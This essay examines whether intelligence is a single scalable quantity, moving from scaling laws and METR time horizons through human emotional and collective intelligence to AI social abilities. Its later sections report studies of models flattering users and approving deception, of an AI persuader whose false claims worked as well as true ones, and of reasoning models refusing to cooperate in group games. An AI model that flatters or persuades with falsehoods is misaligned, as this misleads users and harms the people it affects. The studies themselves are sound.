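Altman writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, mainly computing power and data. If the formula is taken literally, with logarithms to base 10, a model that uses 1,000 units of resources has an intelligence of 3, one that uses 10,000 has 4, and one that uses 100,000 has 5. Going from 3 to 4 takes 9,000 more units, and going from 4 to 5 takes 90,000 more.

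Whether this amounts to steeply diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If we defined a new score as ten to the power of Altman's, the three models would score 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Intelligence would then be proportional to resources, but every prediction about what the models can do would stay the same. Altman avoids a gloomy conclusion in a different way, by claiming that the economic and social value of each extra point rises faster than exponentially. His argument therefore depends mostly on a claim about the value of intelligence rather than its amount.

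The formula also leaves open whether an explosion could happen. If resources grow by the same percentage every year, intelligence rises in a straight line. But if that percentage rises in proportion to intelligence, because more intelligent systems make resources grow faster, then intelligence grows exponentially, even though it is only a logarithm of resources. For that to happen, more intelligent software would have to produce chips and power stations ever more quickly, and those take time to build.

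Altman appeals to scaling laws, which describe how well a model predicts text, a more specific ability than intelligence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI measured precisely, over a very wide range, that a model's error in predicting text falls by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computing power. Altman infers that a model that predicts text better is more intelligent, but no measurement converts an 11% reduction in error into an amount of intelligence.

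### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures AI ability in a familiar unit, human working time. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to several hours, and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

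The horizon is a ratio scale of human working time, since an hour is exactly twice half an hour. But translating a 200-page book takes twice as long as translating a 100-page book without being twice as hard. The horizon also depends on the success rate METR requires. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about an hour at 50% and about a quarter of an hour at 80%.

Horizons can also double when a model becomes only slightly more reliable. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and any mistake ruins it. The table shows how many steps the task can have before the model's chance of completing it falls below 50%.

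| Chance of getting each step right | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |

In the left column, each gain is half the previous one, and the figure can never pass 100%. In the right column, the same models' horizons double each time. Real tasks are less simple, since models can notice and correct mistakes, but the example shows why exponentially growing horizons are not evidence of exponentially growing intelligence. Longer horizons can still matter a great deal in practice, because a system that can work unsupervised for a week is useful in ways that one needing help every hour is not.

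The measure also has an upper limit. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. A model that succeeds at nearly every long task on the list could have a horizon of two days or two months. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one, and most research that lasts for months can't be scored automatically.

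### Whether AI research is speeding up

Horizons measure what models can do in a test, whereas the explosion argument is about whether those abilities make the next model arrive sooner. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported a small but complete example of the loop. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Google's Gemini models to write and test programs, made one part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

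The large difference between the two figures is normal. A 23% speed-up saves about 19% of the time that a step takes, so this step must have accounted for only about 5% of the training. The same arithmetic applies to a research team. If programming takes 40% of the team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the same research takes 64% as long, a speed-up by a factor of 1.56. Even instant programming would speed up research by a factor of only 1.67, unless the experiments and the decisions about them also became faster.

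Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. This is more relevant to the argument than any benchmark, because it concerns the speed of the loop. It counts against a runaway acceleration having already begun there, but it is compatible with a 1.56-fold speed-up, which would be very valuable to a company. The pace of research is also not an amount of intelligence, since it depends partly on how many people and chips a company has, and a new data centre could double it.

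People's impressions of such speed-ups can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools date from early 2025, and the result may not hold for later ones, but it is a good reason to time research instead of relying on researchers' estimates.

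Researchers could test this directly, without deciding how intelligent any model is, by giving successive models the same job of improving an AI system, with the same number of chips and no human help, and recording how long each takes to reach a fixed set of results. If each model also helped to build its successor, steadily shorter times would show the feedback that Good described.

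## Whether social abilities belong to the same quantity

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly concern abilities, such as programming, that a person or a machine can use alone. Dealing with other people is also a skill, and psychologists have tests for parts of it. If people who are good at puzzles are also good at reading faces, one quantity may cover both abilities. Otherwise, a machine could improve greatly at one without improving at the other.

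### Emotional intelligence and *g*

Psychologists have tried to measure social intelligence since 1920. In *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, Bryan and Mayer (2021) recount that early researchers could not show that their tests measured anything besides general intelligence, and that the psychologist Lee Cronbach called the effort fruitless in the 1960s. The effort revived in 1990 with the idea of emotional intelligence, the ability to reason about emotions and to use them in thinking. Some questionnaires ask people to rate their own emotional intelligence, but only tests with right and wrong answers can show whether it is an ability.

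In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) gave 688 students the MSCEIT, the best-known test of this kind, along with tests of reasoning, knowledge and spatial ability. The results fitted best with emotional intelligence in the middle level of Carroll's hierarchy, alongside fluid reasoning and under the general factor, *g*.

On the MSCEIT, the right answers can be the ones most people choose, so someone who notices what most people miss may lose marks. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A conceptual replication of emotional intelligence as a second-stratum factor of intelligence*, therefore repeated the analysis with different tests and 830 people. Participants matched an emotion to each of ten photographs of eyes, then answered questions about what people in short written scenes would feel and what they should do.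 All the correlations were positive. The three emotional tests correlated with one another at 0.50 on average, and with the reasoning tests at 0.38. Emotional intelligence loaded on *g* at 0.70, nearly as high as fluid reasoning at 0.74.

On these figures, emotional intelligence shares about half its variance with *g*. But to make their model work, Evans and colleagues had to assume that *g* explained all the differences in crystallised intelligence, which they measured with a verbal reasoning test. In this model, *g* is the same thing as verbal reasoning, and two of the three emotional tests consisted of written questions. A model without *g*, in which five abilities correlated with one another, fitted the data equally well.

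Bryan and Mayer combined 87 studies with 2,322 correlations. They divided abilities into those that concern people, those that concern things (such as numbers and shapes), and mixed ones (such as vocabulary). Abilities that concern people correlated more strongly with one another than with abilities that concern things. *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals* cites their average correlations for emotional intelligence, which were 0.29 with fluid reasoning and 0.35 with comprehension and knowledge. Tests of understanding emotions correlate with reasoning and knowledge at about 0.43 after correction for error, while tests of perceiving or managing emotions correlate at only about 0.20.

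*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* puts the correlation with other broad abilities much higher, at around 0.60. Most of the difference comes from adjusting for unreliable tests. In the data that Evans and colleagues collected, the ten correlations among the five tests average 0.44 before adjustment and 0.63 after. With or without the adjustment, people who reason well tend to understand emotions well, but there are many exceptions. The correlation is low enough for separate scores to be useful. Bryan and Mayer report that, even after allowing for other abilities, tests of understanding personality help to predict grades in courses about people, but not in science and engineering.

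None of these tests measures whether a person cares about others. A con artist needs to know what a lonely widower feels and what would calm him down, and could get full marks on all of them.

### Children and apes

We can't use correlations among people to learn how our species came to differ from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave young children and apes the same set of tasks. Some tasks were physical, such as following a reward hidden under one of three moving cups, judging which of two plates held more, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching, following someone's gaze, or working out what an adult was trying to do.

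| | Number tested | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 105 | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 59% | 33% |

In one social task, an adult showed how to get a reward out of a plastic tube by popping off the end. Most children copied this, but most apes tried to bite or break the tube. Chimpanzees did much better than the children at using a stick to rake in something out of reach.

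The children had no advantage on the physical tasks, even though their brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If people were simply apes with more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people evolved special skills for learning from others, which give them access to everything their group knows. When they analysed the differences between individuals in 2010, they found separate factors for physical and social tasks among the children, but one combined factor, apart from spatial ability, among the chimpanzees. They found no general factor like *g* in either group.

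Critics such as David Leavens object that the comparison was unfair. The children interacted with an adult of their own species, often with a parent in the room, and had spent two years playing games in which adults point at things. The chimpanzees came from African sanctuaries and interacted with a member of another species. Apes raised in close contact with people are better at following a pointing finger, so upbringing accounts for part of the gap. The children were also very young. A ten-year-old would beat any chimpanzee at most of the physical tasks, which is compatible with a general ability that matures late.

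The result still counts against the idea that greater individual brainpower explains the human lead over chimpanzees that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. The first large gap to appear with age is in learning from others.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

If success depends on working with others, groups may differ in ability in ways that their members' test scores do not predict. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported two studies of 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variance in the first study. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or *c*. It predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer.

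Members' average intelligence correlated with *c* at only 0.15, and the most intelligent member's score at 0.19. Groups did better if their members scored well on a longer version of the eyes test (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns, and the eyes test added almost nothing once they controlled for IQ.

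In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues published the largest analysis since then, combining 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor in group performance and reported that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. Two of the researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, had also worked on the original study. A smaller meta-analysis by Luke Rowe and colleagues, from the same year, found that *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on other group tasks. In the few studies that had measured members' IQ, a group's average IQ correlated with its performance at only 0.06.

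Part of the disagreement may be statistical. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among people, but the average IQ of three people picked at random has a standard deviation of only 8.7. Because random groups differ less in average IQ than individuals do in IQ, teamwork can account for more of the difference in group performance. If one study's groups vary more in IQ than another's, IQ will predict performance better in that study. The eyes test also separates social skill from reasoning poorly. Its answers are words such as "playful" and "irritated", and in the data from Evans and colleagues it correlated at 0.39 with verbal reasoning.

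A better way to measure social skill is to watch people use it. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2023) studied 145 people in 29 teams of five who pooled clues through a chat system. They estimated each person's theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, from how well that person used teammates' information and sent the right message to the right person. People tended to underweight useful but ambiguous clues. The measure of good communication predicted team performance, with a standardised effect of 0.47. That figure is very uncertain because there were only 29 teams, and passing on useful clues is itself part of doing well at the task.

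Groups can also benefit from members who think differently. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik suggests that science reaches the right answer partly because some scientists stick with established theories while others follow the latest evidence. There is no fixed rule for when to abandon a theory, so a field with both kinds of scientist may do better than one whose members all think like its best scientist.

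Current evidence suggests that a group's performance depends on both who its members are and how they work together, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much each contributes. The tasks last a few hours and the group members are usually strangers, so these studies measure cooperation among people with little shared history.

### What a population knows

The case against individual brainpower is stronger over longer periods. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes three European explorers, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern, as the local Yandruwandha people did, but without the careful preparation that removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They wasted away despite eating plenty of it, and Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha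 took him in and fed him.

Henrich attributes human success to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds to it. He illustrates this with two imaginary populations, Geniuses and Butterflies. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of making a particular invention in a lifetime, and a Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each Genius has one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend.

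Suppose a share *p* of the population has the invention. Someone lacks it only if they fail to invent it, which has a probability of 1 − *a*, and also fail to learn it from each of *n* friends, which has a probability of 1 − *p*/2 per friend. The share therefore settles where

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − p/2)ⁿ

The first and last rows of the table are Henrich's own cases. The others change one number at a time.

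| Population | Chance of inventing it alone | Friends | Share who end up with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geniuses | 1 in 10 | 1 | 18% |
| Geniuses, twice as inventive | 1 in 5 | 1 | 33% |
| Geniuses, one extra friend | 1 in 10 | 2 | 48% |
| Butterflies | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% |

One more friend helps the Geniuses more than doubling their inventiveness would. A person with *n* friends passes the invention on to *n*/2 of them on average, so when people have more than two friends it spreads like an infection, and how rarely anyone invents it hardly matters. The model leaves out one advantage of individual ability, because it assumes that Geniuses and Butterflies are equally good at copying. The experience of Burke's party shows that copying can be difficult too.

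Gopnik applies this way of thinking to AI in a 2025 *Science* article with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies than as intelligent agents. They group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses a vast collection of text. On this view, it makes as little sense to ask whether a model is more intelligent than a person as it does to ask whether a library is.

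Comparing language models to libraries explains why models know so much and why the effects of AI depend on who controls it. The comparison is less convincing as a reason to deny that models have abilities of their own. In 2023 Gopnik and her colleagues asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The best choice was a teapot, because of its round base, although a ruler is more closely associated with drawing. On puzzles like this, children chose well about 85% of the time and GPT-4 about 76%, a smaller gap than the comparison would suggest. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, something a library cannot do. Something can also be both a social technology and an agent, as a company is.

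Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, extends the idea to superintelligence. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he thinks it has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they can do things no person can do alone. One of his examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of telling factory workers enough about the whole production process to let them improve their own part. He also stresses common knowledge, which people have when everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it only after a child laughs aloud.

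Whether Weyl is right depends on how superintelligence is defined. A large aircraft manufacturer is far better than any individual at building airliners, but it would probably write a worse novel than a good novelist, so it doesn't meet Bostrom's standard of exceeding people in virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts, which makes existing institutions the benchmark. Weyl's more useful argument is the practical one that AI systems built apart from people become dangerous, because they lack the feedback that keeps institutions stable, and less useful, because they don't fit into how people work.

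Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, go further and call the comparison a category error, since human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. They are right that one person taking an exam against a machine represents humanity poorly. But they compare all of human culture with a single AI system answering prompts by itself, which biases the comparison in humanity's favor. They also say AI systems do not cooperate or negotiate meaning, and that there is no evidence they can take part in collective thinking. Some researchers have already tested these claims.

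### Machines on tests of social understanding

In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. A typical item describes someone whose colleague has stolen his idea and asks for the most effective response. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original studies. The researchers then had GPT-4 write new versions of the tests and gave both versions to 467 people. The original and new versions were equally difficult, and scores on them correlated at 0.46.

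These results show real knowledge of emotions, and the new tests are evidence that the models hadn't only memorised the answers. Two of the five tests were fuller versions of those that Evans and colleagues used. In people they measure something close to verbal reasoning, so it isn't surprising that language models excel at them. The right answers are usually the ones that experts chose, and the models were trained on a great deal of expert writing. The tests don't require test-takers to notice that a colleague is upset without being told, or to help him.

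Tests of theory of mind have produced more uneven results. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at spotting hints and false beliefs but did badly at recognising faux pas, such as a guest insulting some curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. GPT-4 did not say whether the guest knew, but it did well when the researchers asked whether the guest was more likely to have known or not, so its poor results came from not committing to an answer.

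In the same year, Yuling Gu and colleagues tested separately whether models know what someone thinks and whether they can use that knowledge. In one of their stories, Mary picks up a tin of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but some of the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o could say that Mary didn't know about the mould, and it got more than 95% of such questions right. On questions like whether she would pay for the tin or report it, it was right only about half the time. On whether an action like paying was reasonable, it was right about 15% of the time, because it tended to blame people for what they could not have known. Later models may do better, but the study identifies a gap that ordinary tests of false belief miss. The gap also involves more than understanding, because holding people responsible includes judging them fairly by what they knew.

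### Cooperation in games

Repeated games come a little closer to life with other people, because players face the consequences of their earlier moves. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play simple two-player games for ten rounds each. GPT-4 did well at games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But if its partner betrayed it once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 kept betraying for the rest of the game, unless the researchers had told it that the other player might make mistakes.

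Suppose two players play ten rounds of a game in which each gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. If one player betrays the other in the first round and cooperates from then on, the betrayed player collects 9 × 10 = 90 points by betraying in every later round, or 9 × 8 = 72 by forgiving and cooperating. The two players together earn 100 points in the first case and 154 in the second. GPT-4's refusal to forgive was therefore the better choice for its own score, but most people would not want a neighbour who behaved that way.

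GPT-4 did worse in a game where two players want to do something together but prefer different things. The fair solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even with a partner who alternated. It could predict the alternation when asked, but didn't act on the prediction. When Akata and colleagues told it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, coordination improved, including in a study with 195 people as partners.

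More reasoning does not necessarily bring more cooperation. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado reported in 2025 that a model without extended reasoning shared its points in a public goods game 96% of the time, and a reasoning model only 20% of the time. In this game, players put points into a pool that is doubled and divided equally. If four players each contribute 100 points, each gets 200 back. Whatever the others do, a player ends up with 50 more by keeping the 100 points than by contributing them, but if everyone keeps them, everyone has only 100. When the models played repeatedly, groups with more reasoning models earned fewer points.

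These models were better at mathematics and programming but worse for their group, the opposite of a positive manifold. They lacked a goal that included the other players, rather than social ability, and their developers could give them such a goal by training them differently. The reasoning models correctly worked out which choice had the highest payoff for them, and in a single round they would score well for this on a measure of success at goals.

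### Persuasion

Persuasion is the social ability in which machines have the clearest lead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

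| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, and a week's notice | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
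| AI | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, but no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

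The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. The AI's advantage is a small-scale example of what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variance in persuasiveness. That figure exaggerates how predictable any one conversation would be, because group averages hide much of the variation between conversations.

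People who talked to the AI rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers. But the persuaders' false claims were about as effective as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The AI achieved its goal of persuading people, but that doesn't show whether it wanted what was good for them. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on those who build and deploy the systems, since the audience can't enforce it. A system's persuasiveness doesn't determine whether anyone is answerable for its accuracy.

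The persuaders were also strangers. If Ruth invents a statistic to talk her mother, Margaret, into accepting a carer, she will have to face her when it turns out to be false. Margaret knows this, which is one reason for her to believe Ruth. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts, or in spoken conversation. The lead also shrank over time. When they contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared.

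### Flattery

AI models can be too agreeable. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

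Flattery takes social skill, since the model has to infer what the user wants to hear. It is also the best evidence here that such skill can exist without care. Mencius would have recognised it as help given to win favour. A company that measures success by satisfaction, and so trains a model on users' ratings, will reward the model for flattery. When a user asks about a quarrel, the other person in it does not get to rate the answer.

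### Working with a machine

Skill with people also matters for using AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without a language model. GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised them by 23. People who did well alone also did best with a model's help, but those who did badly alone improved the most.

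Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), treating these abilities as separate predicted people's answers better than treating them as one, by about five times the margin of error. Users also made progress on problems that neither they nor the AI could solve alone, so they were doing more than delegating the work. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI but no better alone. The same person also got better replies when their messages showed more attention to information the AI might lack.

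This is good evidence that test scores from solitary work miss something. It is weaker evidence that the two abilities are unrelated, because distinct traits can still be correlated, as height and weight are. The estimated benefit of AI for someone with no theory of mind was about zero (−0.07), but the uncertainty ranged from −0.84 to 0.70, which includes both substantial harm and substantial help.

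Groups that mixed people and AI also did better than groups of only people or only AI in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, where players tried to guess a hidden word. They saw how close in meaning the best earlier guess had come, then guessed again. Choosing members by their solo scores would not have produced the best group, because a group made up only of the kind that scored better alone would have done worse than the mixed group.

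The skill that Riedl and Weidmann measured is working out what a partner knows and telling it what it needs. People presumably learned this from one another, by explaining things to friends and children who misunderstood them. They can also use it with a program that they owe nothing to and that has no stake in the answer, so in this setting understanding a partner doesn't require caring about it or sharing a life with it. Nobody has yet had time to study whether people who grow up explaining themselves mainly to machines will learn the skill equally well.
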